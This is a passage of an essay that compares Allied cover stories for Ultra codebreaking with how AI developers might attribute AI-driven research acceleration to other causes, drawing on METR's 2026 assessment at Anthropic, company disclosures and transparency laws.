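Radar's reach was limited. Radio waves hardly penetrate sea water, and in a British trial in 1942 an advanced airborne set detected surfaced submarines at only about 12 miles. But the Germans knew that the Allies were ahead in radar and could not be sure how far. Hinsley acted out the resulting German inquiry for his audience. One officer asks whether Enigma is unsafe, the cipher experts say that it cannot be, and somebody concludes that it must be "this bloody radar". The scene is a caricature, but it agrees with Admiral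 Dönitz's war diary. Early in 1943 he wrote that, apart from two or three doubtful cases, the Allies were locating U-boats mainly with airborne radar and then steering convoys around them.

Dönitz was partly right. In his London lecture, Hinsley said that the Allied offensive of 1943 would have been impossible without better radar, direction finding by escorts, carrier groups and aircraft that could cover the mid-Atlantic. Ultra made all of these more effective. An investigator of a particular sinking would often have found a real aircraft equipped with radar, so the explanation held up under many checks even though it left out the decrypts.

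U-boat headquarters explained the loss of its supply submarines in much the same way. After U-118 sank near its meeting place in June 1943, the same American carrier group sank a second supply submarine, U-487, on 13 July, about 45 nautical miles from where U-487 was due to meet other boats. On 16 August headquarters told all boats at sea that one or more carriers were protecting the convoys between America and Gibraltar, citing repulsed attacks and the "unexplained loss of several submarines homeward bound". It warned the boats to expect carrier aircraft anywhere between Gibraltar, New York and latitude 25 degrees north.

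As in the Mediterranean, the Germans explained well-aimed attacks by greatly overestimating the area the Allies were watching. The Allies did not need to invent these carriers, because they had a few and the Germans imagined them operating across the ocean.

The Germans put a good deal of effort into finding an explanation. According to OP-20-G, their naval communications service set up a section in August 1943 to study how the Allies were locating U-boats, by radar or otherwise. Headquarters asked boats to report strange underwater noises and tried to work out whether they were new kinds of sonar, search buoys, bluff or marine life. It sent out its findings in a numbered series of messages, which the Americans read.

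The Allies could therefore watch the Germans pursue the wrong explanations almost as it happened. The messages are much better evidence than a codebreaker's memory decades later, but they are one-sided, because a staff that suspected its cipher would have been foolish to discuss the suspicion in that cipher with every boat at sea. They show that the Germans took radar and other devices seriously, but don't rule out that someone in Berlin was worried about Enigma.

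### The Metox story

From 1942 the Germans fitted U-boats with Metox, a radar warning receiver. It detected the older British airborne radar, which had a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, early enough for a boat to dive. In March 1943 British aircraft began using radar with a wavelength of about ten centimetres, which Metox could not detect. They attacked surfaced boats that had received no warning.

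The U.S. Navy's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3 Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* describes what the Germans tried next. They improved the receivers, then investigated whether the Allies were using infra-red detectors. In the summer of 1943 they became "obsessed" with the idea that Allied aircraft were homing on radiation from the receivers, and lost valuable time developing sets that radiated less.

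The theory had some basis, because a receiver of this type does give off a weak signal. The Germans also had a clue to the right answer in a centimetric radar set they had recovered early in 1943 from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam. They apparently took several months to establish that aircraft were also using such sets against U-boats.

A British prisoner, by the usual account a captured RAF officer, told his interrogators that aircraft could indeed home on Metox. *Horchtag*, an online history that follows German radio traffic over the Bay of Biscay, gives the order of events:

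- At the end of July 1943, headquarters told boats to use Metox sparingly, because it already feared that aircraft were homing on the set.
- The prisoner's statement then seemed to confirm the fear, and by 12 August headquarters had told boats to stop using Metox altogether.
- Two days later, it ordered boats crossing the Bay of Biscay to surface only at night, as far as possible, and only to charge their batteries.
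- On 8 September, headquarters noted that aircraft had hardly spotted or attacked a boat since a new receiver, Wanze, had replaced Metox.

The September entry looked like proof, but the boats' new orders to spend less time on the surface are a likelier reason for the improvement than the new receiver, Wanze. The Germans introduced both at about the same time, and staying submerged longer makes a boat harder to find with any radar. Wanze also could not detect the ten-centimetre radar.

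The British may have planned the prisoner's story, but neither *Horchtag* nor Hinsley identifies an order to say anything about Metox. *Horchtag* calls the story an "inspired piece of misinformation", which could mean either that somebody had put him up to it or that he had a brilliant idea. Hinsley's account of instructions to pilots makes a plan possible, but the story Hinsley describes was about radar that could see under water, while the captured pilot said that aircraft homed on the U-boats' own receivers.

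The timing also means that no plan is needed to explain what the prisoner said. The Germans already suspected Metox before he spoke, so an interrogator may have asked him about it directly, and he had only to agree. He probably improvised, though a record of his briefing or interrogation could show otherwise.

The Metox story is also weaker evidence about Ultra than it appears, because it mainly hid the new radar. It did help protect Ultra, since the Germans spent the summer looking for a fault in the boats' equipment when they might have been examining the boats' messages.

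### Did trust in Enigma matter more than cover?

The main rival explanation for German confidence is that the Germans would have trusted Enigma whatever the Allies did. Hinsley gave this as the main reason. The Axis states had not imagined the methods and machines Bletchley used, so they did not allow for them when they designed their ciphers. Later in the talk he said that Allied precautions were "perhaps no less important", so he does not settle the question.

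German cipher reviews show how strong this trust was. In 1940 Erhard Maertens, a senior naval signals officer, considered whether the British might have used papers from a sunken U-boat to reroute a convoy. He listed four things that would all have had to happen:

1. The crew failed to destroy the machine or change its settings.
2. The soluble ink on the secret papers failed to run.
3. The enemy worked out how the actual settings differed from the printed list.
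4. The enemy solved the messages and got the right intelligence from them in time to move the convoy.

Maertens thought each of these unlikely and the combination impossible. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all four together would be one in 10,000, the starting figure for the more trusting investigator in the table. But they were not independent, because a crew that abandoned its boat in a panic might well leave both the machine intact and the papers dry. Maertens also considered only what an enemy could do with captured material, although Bletchley could often find new settings without it.

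In October 1941 Maertens reviewed the cipher again, after the British had captured another U-boat and attacked the meeting at Tarrafal Bay. He could not believe that the British would have bungled such a good opportunity if they had been reading the messages. HMS *Clyde*'s poor shooting at Tarrafal Bay had unintentionally given the Germans a reason to trust the cipher.

Cases where cover was thin show most clearly that trust in Enigma mattered. In June 1941 the Royal Navy caught nine German supply ships in three weeks. If the trusting investigator, who started with odds of 1 to 9,999 that Enigma was being read, had treated these as nine independent attacks without cover, he would have raised the probability to about 66 per cent. The German navy kept using Enigma, so either it trusted the machine even more than he did, or it blamed several of the losses on one cause, such as captured papers.

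Cover still matters, because trust sets only the starting odds and cover determines how fast they change. Using the same invented figures, the table below shows how many attacks it takes before the investigator thinks it more likely than not that the cipher is broken.

| Starting odds that the cipher is broken | Attacks without cover | Attacks with cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 5 | 26 |
| 1 to 9,999 | 9 | 51 |

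A hundred times more trust roughly doubles the number of attacks that the secret can survive, while cover makes it more than five times as large. Trust alone could have protected the secret through a reckless month, but it is less likely to have done so through dozens of attacks on convoys over a year and a half, with no aircraft overhead to explain any of them.

Suspicion could also do the Allies great harm, because a nervous signals officer could tighten security without proof that anyone had broken his cipher. After the loss of the *Bismarck*, the German navy kept Enigma but changed some of its operating procedures. The four-rotor machine it introduced in 1942 kept Bletchley out of the Atlantic U-boat messages for ten months, though it is unclear how much suspicion contributed to that change.

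The Germans understood the need for cover because they had a similar rule. OP-20-G describes a captured German naval intelligence bulletin from June 1944, which warned that the enemy would change his ciphers if he learned that the Germans were reading them. Officers could send urgent information from decrypts by radio only if they paraphrased it and left out the source. The Germans therefore knew that a navy reading enemy messages would hide the fact, but they do not seem to have concluded that they should give less weight to innocent explanations for Allied success.

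The Americans also found it difficult to tell whether the enemy had broken Allied ciphers. According to *German Intelligence on Allied Convoys in the Atlantic*, German messages in the winter of 1943–44 correctly identified convoys between the United States and the Mediterranean. American analysts studied these messages intensively but could not prove that the Germans had broken a cipher. They found that the Germans could have tracked the convoys' timetable from the pattern of Allied radio traffic alone. An Axis investigator who had only wrecks and sightings to work from was in a much worse position than these analysts, who were reading the enemy's own messages. His failure does not necessarily mean that he was stupid or that the cover was brilliant.

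### Were the rules good enough?

USCIB's reviewers called the late-war regulations sound and adequate, and thought commands could carry them out. They also concluded that the regulations allowed the greatest possible operational use of the intelligence, even when it needed some disguise.

The organisations behind the review were judging their own work, as the German naval communications service was when it ruled on the safety of its own ciphers. USCIB's members included the services that had written and enforced the rules, and the person who drafted the review relied on his own recollection for at least one wartime episode. However, a security committee advising on what to tell allied officers might also gain from finding faults.

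The reviewers overstated one point when they wrote that in the Atlantic "no word or suspicion of the real truth" had ever reached the enemy. Dönitz had suspected several times that his ciphers were compromised and had ordered inquiries, and Hinsley thought German suspicion was strongest in that theatre. The Allies had held the German navy's captured records for about six years by then, so the reviewers could have checked.

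The outcome supports a more modest version of their verdict. Nothing the Allies did with Ultra led Germany or Italy to abandon their main cipher machines, so the precautions were good enough in the conditions of that war. Commands sometimes attacked without cover and the secret survived, which suggests that the Allies could have relaxed the rules a little. It does not show that the Allies could have done without the rules, because such attacks were few and an Axis investigator would have seen them among many more that had an ordinary explanation.

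The case that the Axis believed the cover is strongest in the Mediterranean, where the Allies repeated the same procedure for many months and the Axis reportedly reached the intended conclusion about British search forces. In the Atlantic, the Germans came up with much of the false explanation themselves, and Allied stories about radar mostly encouraged them to keep believing it.

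## Could an AI developer credit AI-driven gains to other causes?

An Axis investigator could see that ships had sunk but had to work out why. People outside an AI company are in a similar position when its models start improving faster, because they can test the models but cannot watch the company make them.

In this comparison, the secret is how much a developer's own AI systems speed up its research, and the visible sign is faster progress. If those systems caused an improvement, the developer could credit it to more computing power, new staff, better data or its researchers' ideas. All four do improve models, just as search aircraft did find convoys.

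The secret would resemble Y more than Ultra. Everyone knows that AI developers use AI, though not how much they use it, just as the Germans knew that the Allies listened to their low-grade radio traffic. A developer could therefore understate how much AI helped without having to deny using it.

An AI developer might credit AI-driven gains to other causes to stop rivals from copying its methods or to avoid new regulation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that evidence of AI systems outperforming researchers could alarm the public about unemployment or an uncontrollable "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors.

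### Why outsiders cannot separate the causes

Developers used to publish much of what an outsider would need to check what caused a gain. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, amount of data or training time of several of their largest systems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure progress from what remains public. Google DeepMind, itself a developer, paid for the work. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability scale. They then related capability to computing power:

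C = k × ln F + b

- C is a model's capability score.
- F is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.
- k shows how much capability rises with compute.
- b covers everything else that makes a model better, such as improved methods.

Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, and the average estimate of k was 0.168. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, each year a developer needed only about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. But Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of models, and the results differed widely. Their estimates of the yearly gain ranged from 1 to 50 times.

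A large AI contribution could fit inside that range. Suppose people working alone would achieve a sixfold gain each year, and AI helps them do two years' work in one. The yearly gain would then be 36-fold (6 × 6), which is still below 50. Even a perfect estimate of k would not show what caused the gains, because b combines human ideas, better data and AI-driven gains in one number.

A developer could also mislead outsiders by exaggerating its compute. Doubling F adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12, to capability, which is about two-fifths of a normal year's rise in b. If the developer claimed twice the compute it had used, outsiders would credit that 0.12 to hardware. To hide the same amount again the next year, it would have to claim four times the true figure, and data centres and their electricity use are hard to fake.

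A sudden change of pace is easier to spot than the causes of steady progress, because an error in k affects the years before and after alike. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. When the pace had not changed, their method still raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, one alarm would multiply the odds of an acceleration by only about 2.6, which would raise an outsider's estimate from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent. The outsider would still not know the cause.

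A developer could plausibly credit much faster progress to a new technique devised by people, because there is a recent precedent. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to real models, they found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled from about April 2024, a few months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also reports an acceleration, on three of four measures, and credits it to reasoning models.

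A developer could also plausibly credit AI-driven gains to more computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that an exceptional increase in training compute might explain the unusually large advance that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, achieved with its Mythos model. He had no way to check this from outside the company.

### What inspectors found at Anthropic

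Staff from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, later worked at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

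If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase and other causes for the remaining 0.2. To hide its AI-driven gains completely, Anthropic would have had to find another explanation for that 0.8.

An AI developer could have hidden most of the acceleration without inventing anything. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on choices in the analysis, and came to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. A developer that published only the 1.1 figure would have had almost no acceleration to explain. It would be using hidden knowledge to select real evidence, as Allied staffs did with photographs and prisoners' statements, and anyone who checked the calculation would find it sound.

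A developer can also hide the visible sign of AI-driven gains by not releasing its models. METR counted models that Anthropic had not released, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company had finished training three of them between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), including these newer models made METR's figure higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 times, which was published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

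The commentator thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had not otherwise changed. The Allies needed cover stories because they could not hide a sunken tanker from its owners, but a developer can keep a model to itself for months, giving up sales while still using it for research, and needs no cover story during that time.

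METR's access did not establish what caused the faster progress of late 2025, though METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed. Infobae adds that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The 80 per cent figure is an informed judgement by people who saw the records, but they were very unsure of it.

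### What developers disclose

Developers have published several figures on automation, but each measures something different. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic calculated the share from its own records, including workplace messages on Slack.

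The 26 per cent is a share of work, not of progress. Claude might lead many routine tasks that barely affect the next model. It might also suggest an important idea in a project that a human leads, and the index would not count that work as led by Claude.

By mid-August 2026, the research organisation at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company also announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

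eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI itself illustrates how hard it is to identify causes. Its researchers were running more experiments each as they adopted its coding agents, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown a great deal. A developer could truthfully credit either one.

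Anthropic later published hours as well. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents directed by individual employees were working six times as many hours as the employees did. But agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the sixfold figure includes that waiting, agents did only about 1.2 hours of active work for each hour an employee worked. Comparing the sixfold figure with OpenAI's 3.1 would therefore mean little.

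Both developers measure their own results, and they have a commercial reason to report high ones because they sell the systems they are assessing. Anthropic was also preparing to offer shares to the public. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results voluntarily for marketing and recruitment, and perhaps to leave out weak ones. The British had no reason to boast about Ultra during the war, but AI developers do, so outsiders have to allow for exaggeration as well as concealment.

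### Has any developer done this?

No developer is known to have passed off an AI-driven gain as the result of hardware, new staff, data or human ideas. The closest known case is a dispute over the size of a gain that the developer openly credited to AI.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that METR read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

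Brinsa is a commentator retelling METR's findings. If he is right, the public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. That made the gain sound smaller without giving it a false cause.

The wording could still have mattered, because a developer has a reason to keep its estimate just below any threshold that would bring extra duties. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

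Anthropic also removed from METR's report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

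This was secrecy, not a cover story, because Anthropic acknowledged the redactions and publicly agreed that AI was speeding up its research. But readers still have to judge a conclusion without seeing its source, as British officers did when they received decrypts credited to a spy. Readers are better off in one respect, because METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

### How a developer's position differs from the Allies'

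Many employees would know a developer's secret, but that would not necessarily expose it. The thousands who worked at Bletchley kept Ultra from the public for nearly thirty years. However, they were keeping a state secret they had learned in wartime, whereas AI researchers can resign, join a competitor and take their general knowledge with them, even if their contracts forbid them to share documents.

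Some employees also speak out when they leave. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His departure shows how quickly a former employee can reach the public, though he did not accuse Anthropic of giving false reasons for its progress.

A developer that credited AI-driven gains to other causes would be deceiving investors, customers and regulators, whereas the Allies were deceiving a wartime enemy and nobody expected them to be truthful. Companies may keep trade secrets, but US securities law forbids them to mislead investors about important facts. If a company told shareholders that new staff had produced a gain when its records showed that AI had, it could face lawsuits and embarrassment. It would usually be safer to say nothing about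 the cause than to give a false one.

An AI developer would also have less to lose from exposure than the Allies had. If Germany had learned that the Allies were reading Enigma messages, it could have changed Enigma and cut them off. A developer's systems would still work after outsiders learned that it owed most of its progress to AI. Rivals might copy the method and governments might restrict it, but the developer would keep the gain unless someone forced it to stop. It therefore has less reason to accept the legal risk of an elaborate lie.

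### How to test an explanation

Each innocent explanation should leave records that an inspector could examine.

| Explanation | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| More computing power | Compute used to train each model, run experiments and operate AI agents |
| New staff | When people joined, how senior they were and which improvements they worked on |
| Better data | Results of the same training method with the old data and the new |
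| Human ideas | Dated notes, code history and logs of researchers' exchanges with AI systems |

The compute records would have to show what the computing power was used for. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power used for that class of models fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so an inspector who saw only total computing use would hardly have noticed the change.

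Crediting faster progress to "more computing power" can be accurate and still obscure the role of AI, because AI agents run on computers too. If a developer doubled its compute and used the extra to run thousands of agents, the agents might be the real cause of the faster progress. Chan and colleagues therefore propose tracking how companies divide compute among activities, since automation could shift compute towards running models internally. They also propose tracking compute as a share of research spending, because a rise relative to labour costs could indicate automation.

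Inspectors could have more evidence than Axis investigators had, because AI agents produce extensive records of their work. Chan and colleagues think this could make the work easier to audit than the same work by people. An inspector could trace an improvement back to the first suggestion, and the result might surprise even the researcher who received the credit. Someone who develops an AI system's half-formed suggestion over several weeks may sincerely remember it as their own idea. A developer could then credit the wrong cause without anyone lying, much as a pilot could honestly describe an arranged search as a routine patrol.

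Trials can measure the effect of AI more directly. The developer would give similar research tasks to people working alone, people using AI, and AI systems alone, then compare the results. Chan and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and their results depend heavily on the tasks. A developer that wanted to understate its AI-driven gains could choose ambiguous problems on which AI helps little, so the inspector should choose the tasks.

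A trial on single tasks also would not show how much AI speeds up the whole company. Suppose AI makes 55 per cent of the work on a project twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of its original time, or about half. This may help explain why Anthropic's staff reported being about twelve times as productive with the company's best internal model, while METR put the overall acceleration at about a factor of two.

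Staff are also poor judges of their own speed. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. That result is too old to apply to current systems, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reported speed gains. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a longer trial to repeat and extend the first. METR treated the twelvefold figure, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence.

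METR had made a similar criticism in May 2026. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The review objected to the size of the staff survey behind it and to how the company had asked the questions. Interviews are more useful for establishing facts, such as who proposed a change and when, than for estimating a speed-up.

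Inspectors who stay inside a company could compare all these sources over time. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. Under the terms of a separate study, METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Those terms suggest one protection the evaluators would need. If they could not publish the compute records, they should still be free to say whether the records supported the company's explanation.

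### What the law requires

Most of this checking is voluntary. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", although some early transparency laws exist.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is one of them. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. It does not require them to measure how much AI speeds up their research. A false explanation for a gain would break the law only if it also misled people about a catastrophic risk, which could be hard to prove.

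The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with compute. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to document the compute and time used for training, and regulators can request these records. The records could expose a false claim about hardware. The rule would probably not help with a model that a company kept for its own use, and Anthropic's unreleased models were part of the reason METR's estimate was higher than the company's.

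Neither law requires trials with and without AI or evaluators inside the company. OpenAI has proposed that governments require AI developers, including OpenAI itself, to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one developer's false figure. New US federal rules looked unlikely in September 2026, when President Trump rejected the idea after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation.

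Protection for whistleblowers is also incomplete. The California law covers employees who assess or manage serious safety risks, so it might not protect a hardware engineer who noticed that the published compute figures were wrong. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would cover a wider range of workers. At publicly traded developers, existing federal law also protects employees who report that the company has deceived its shareholders.
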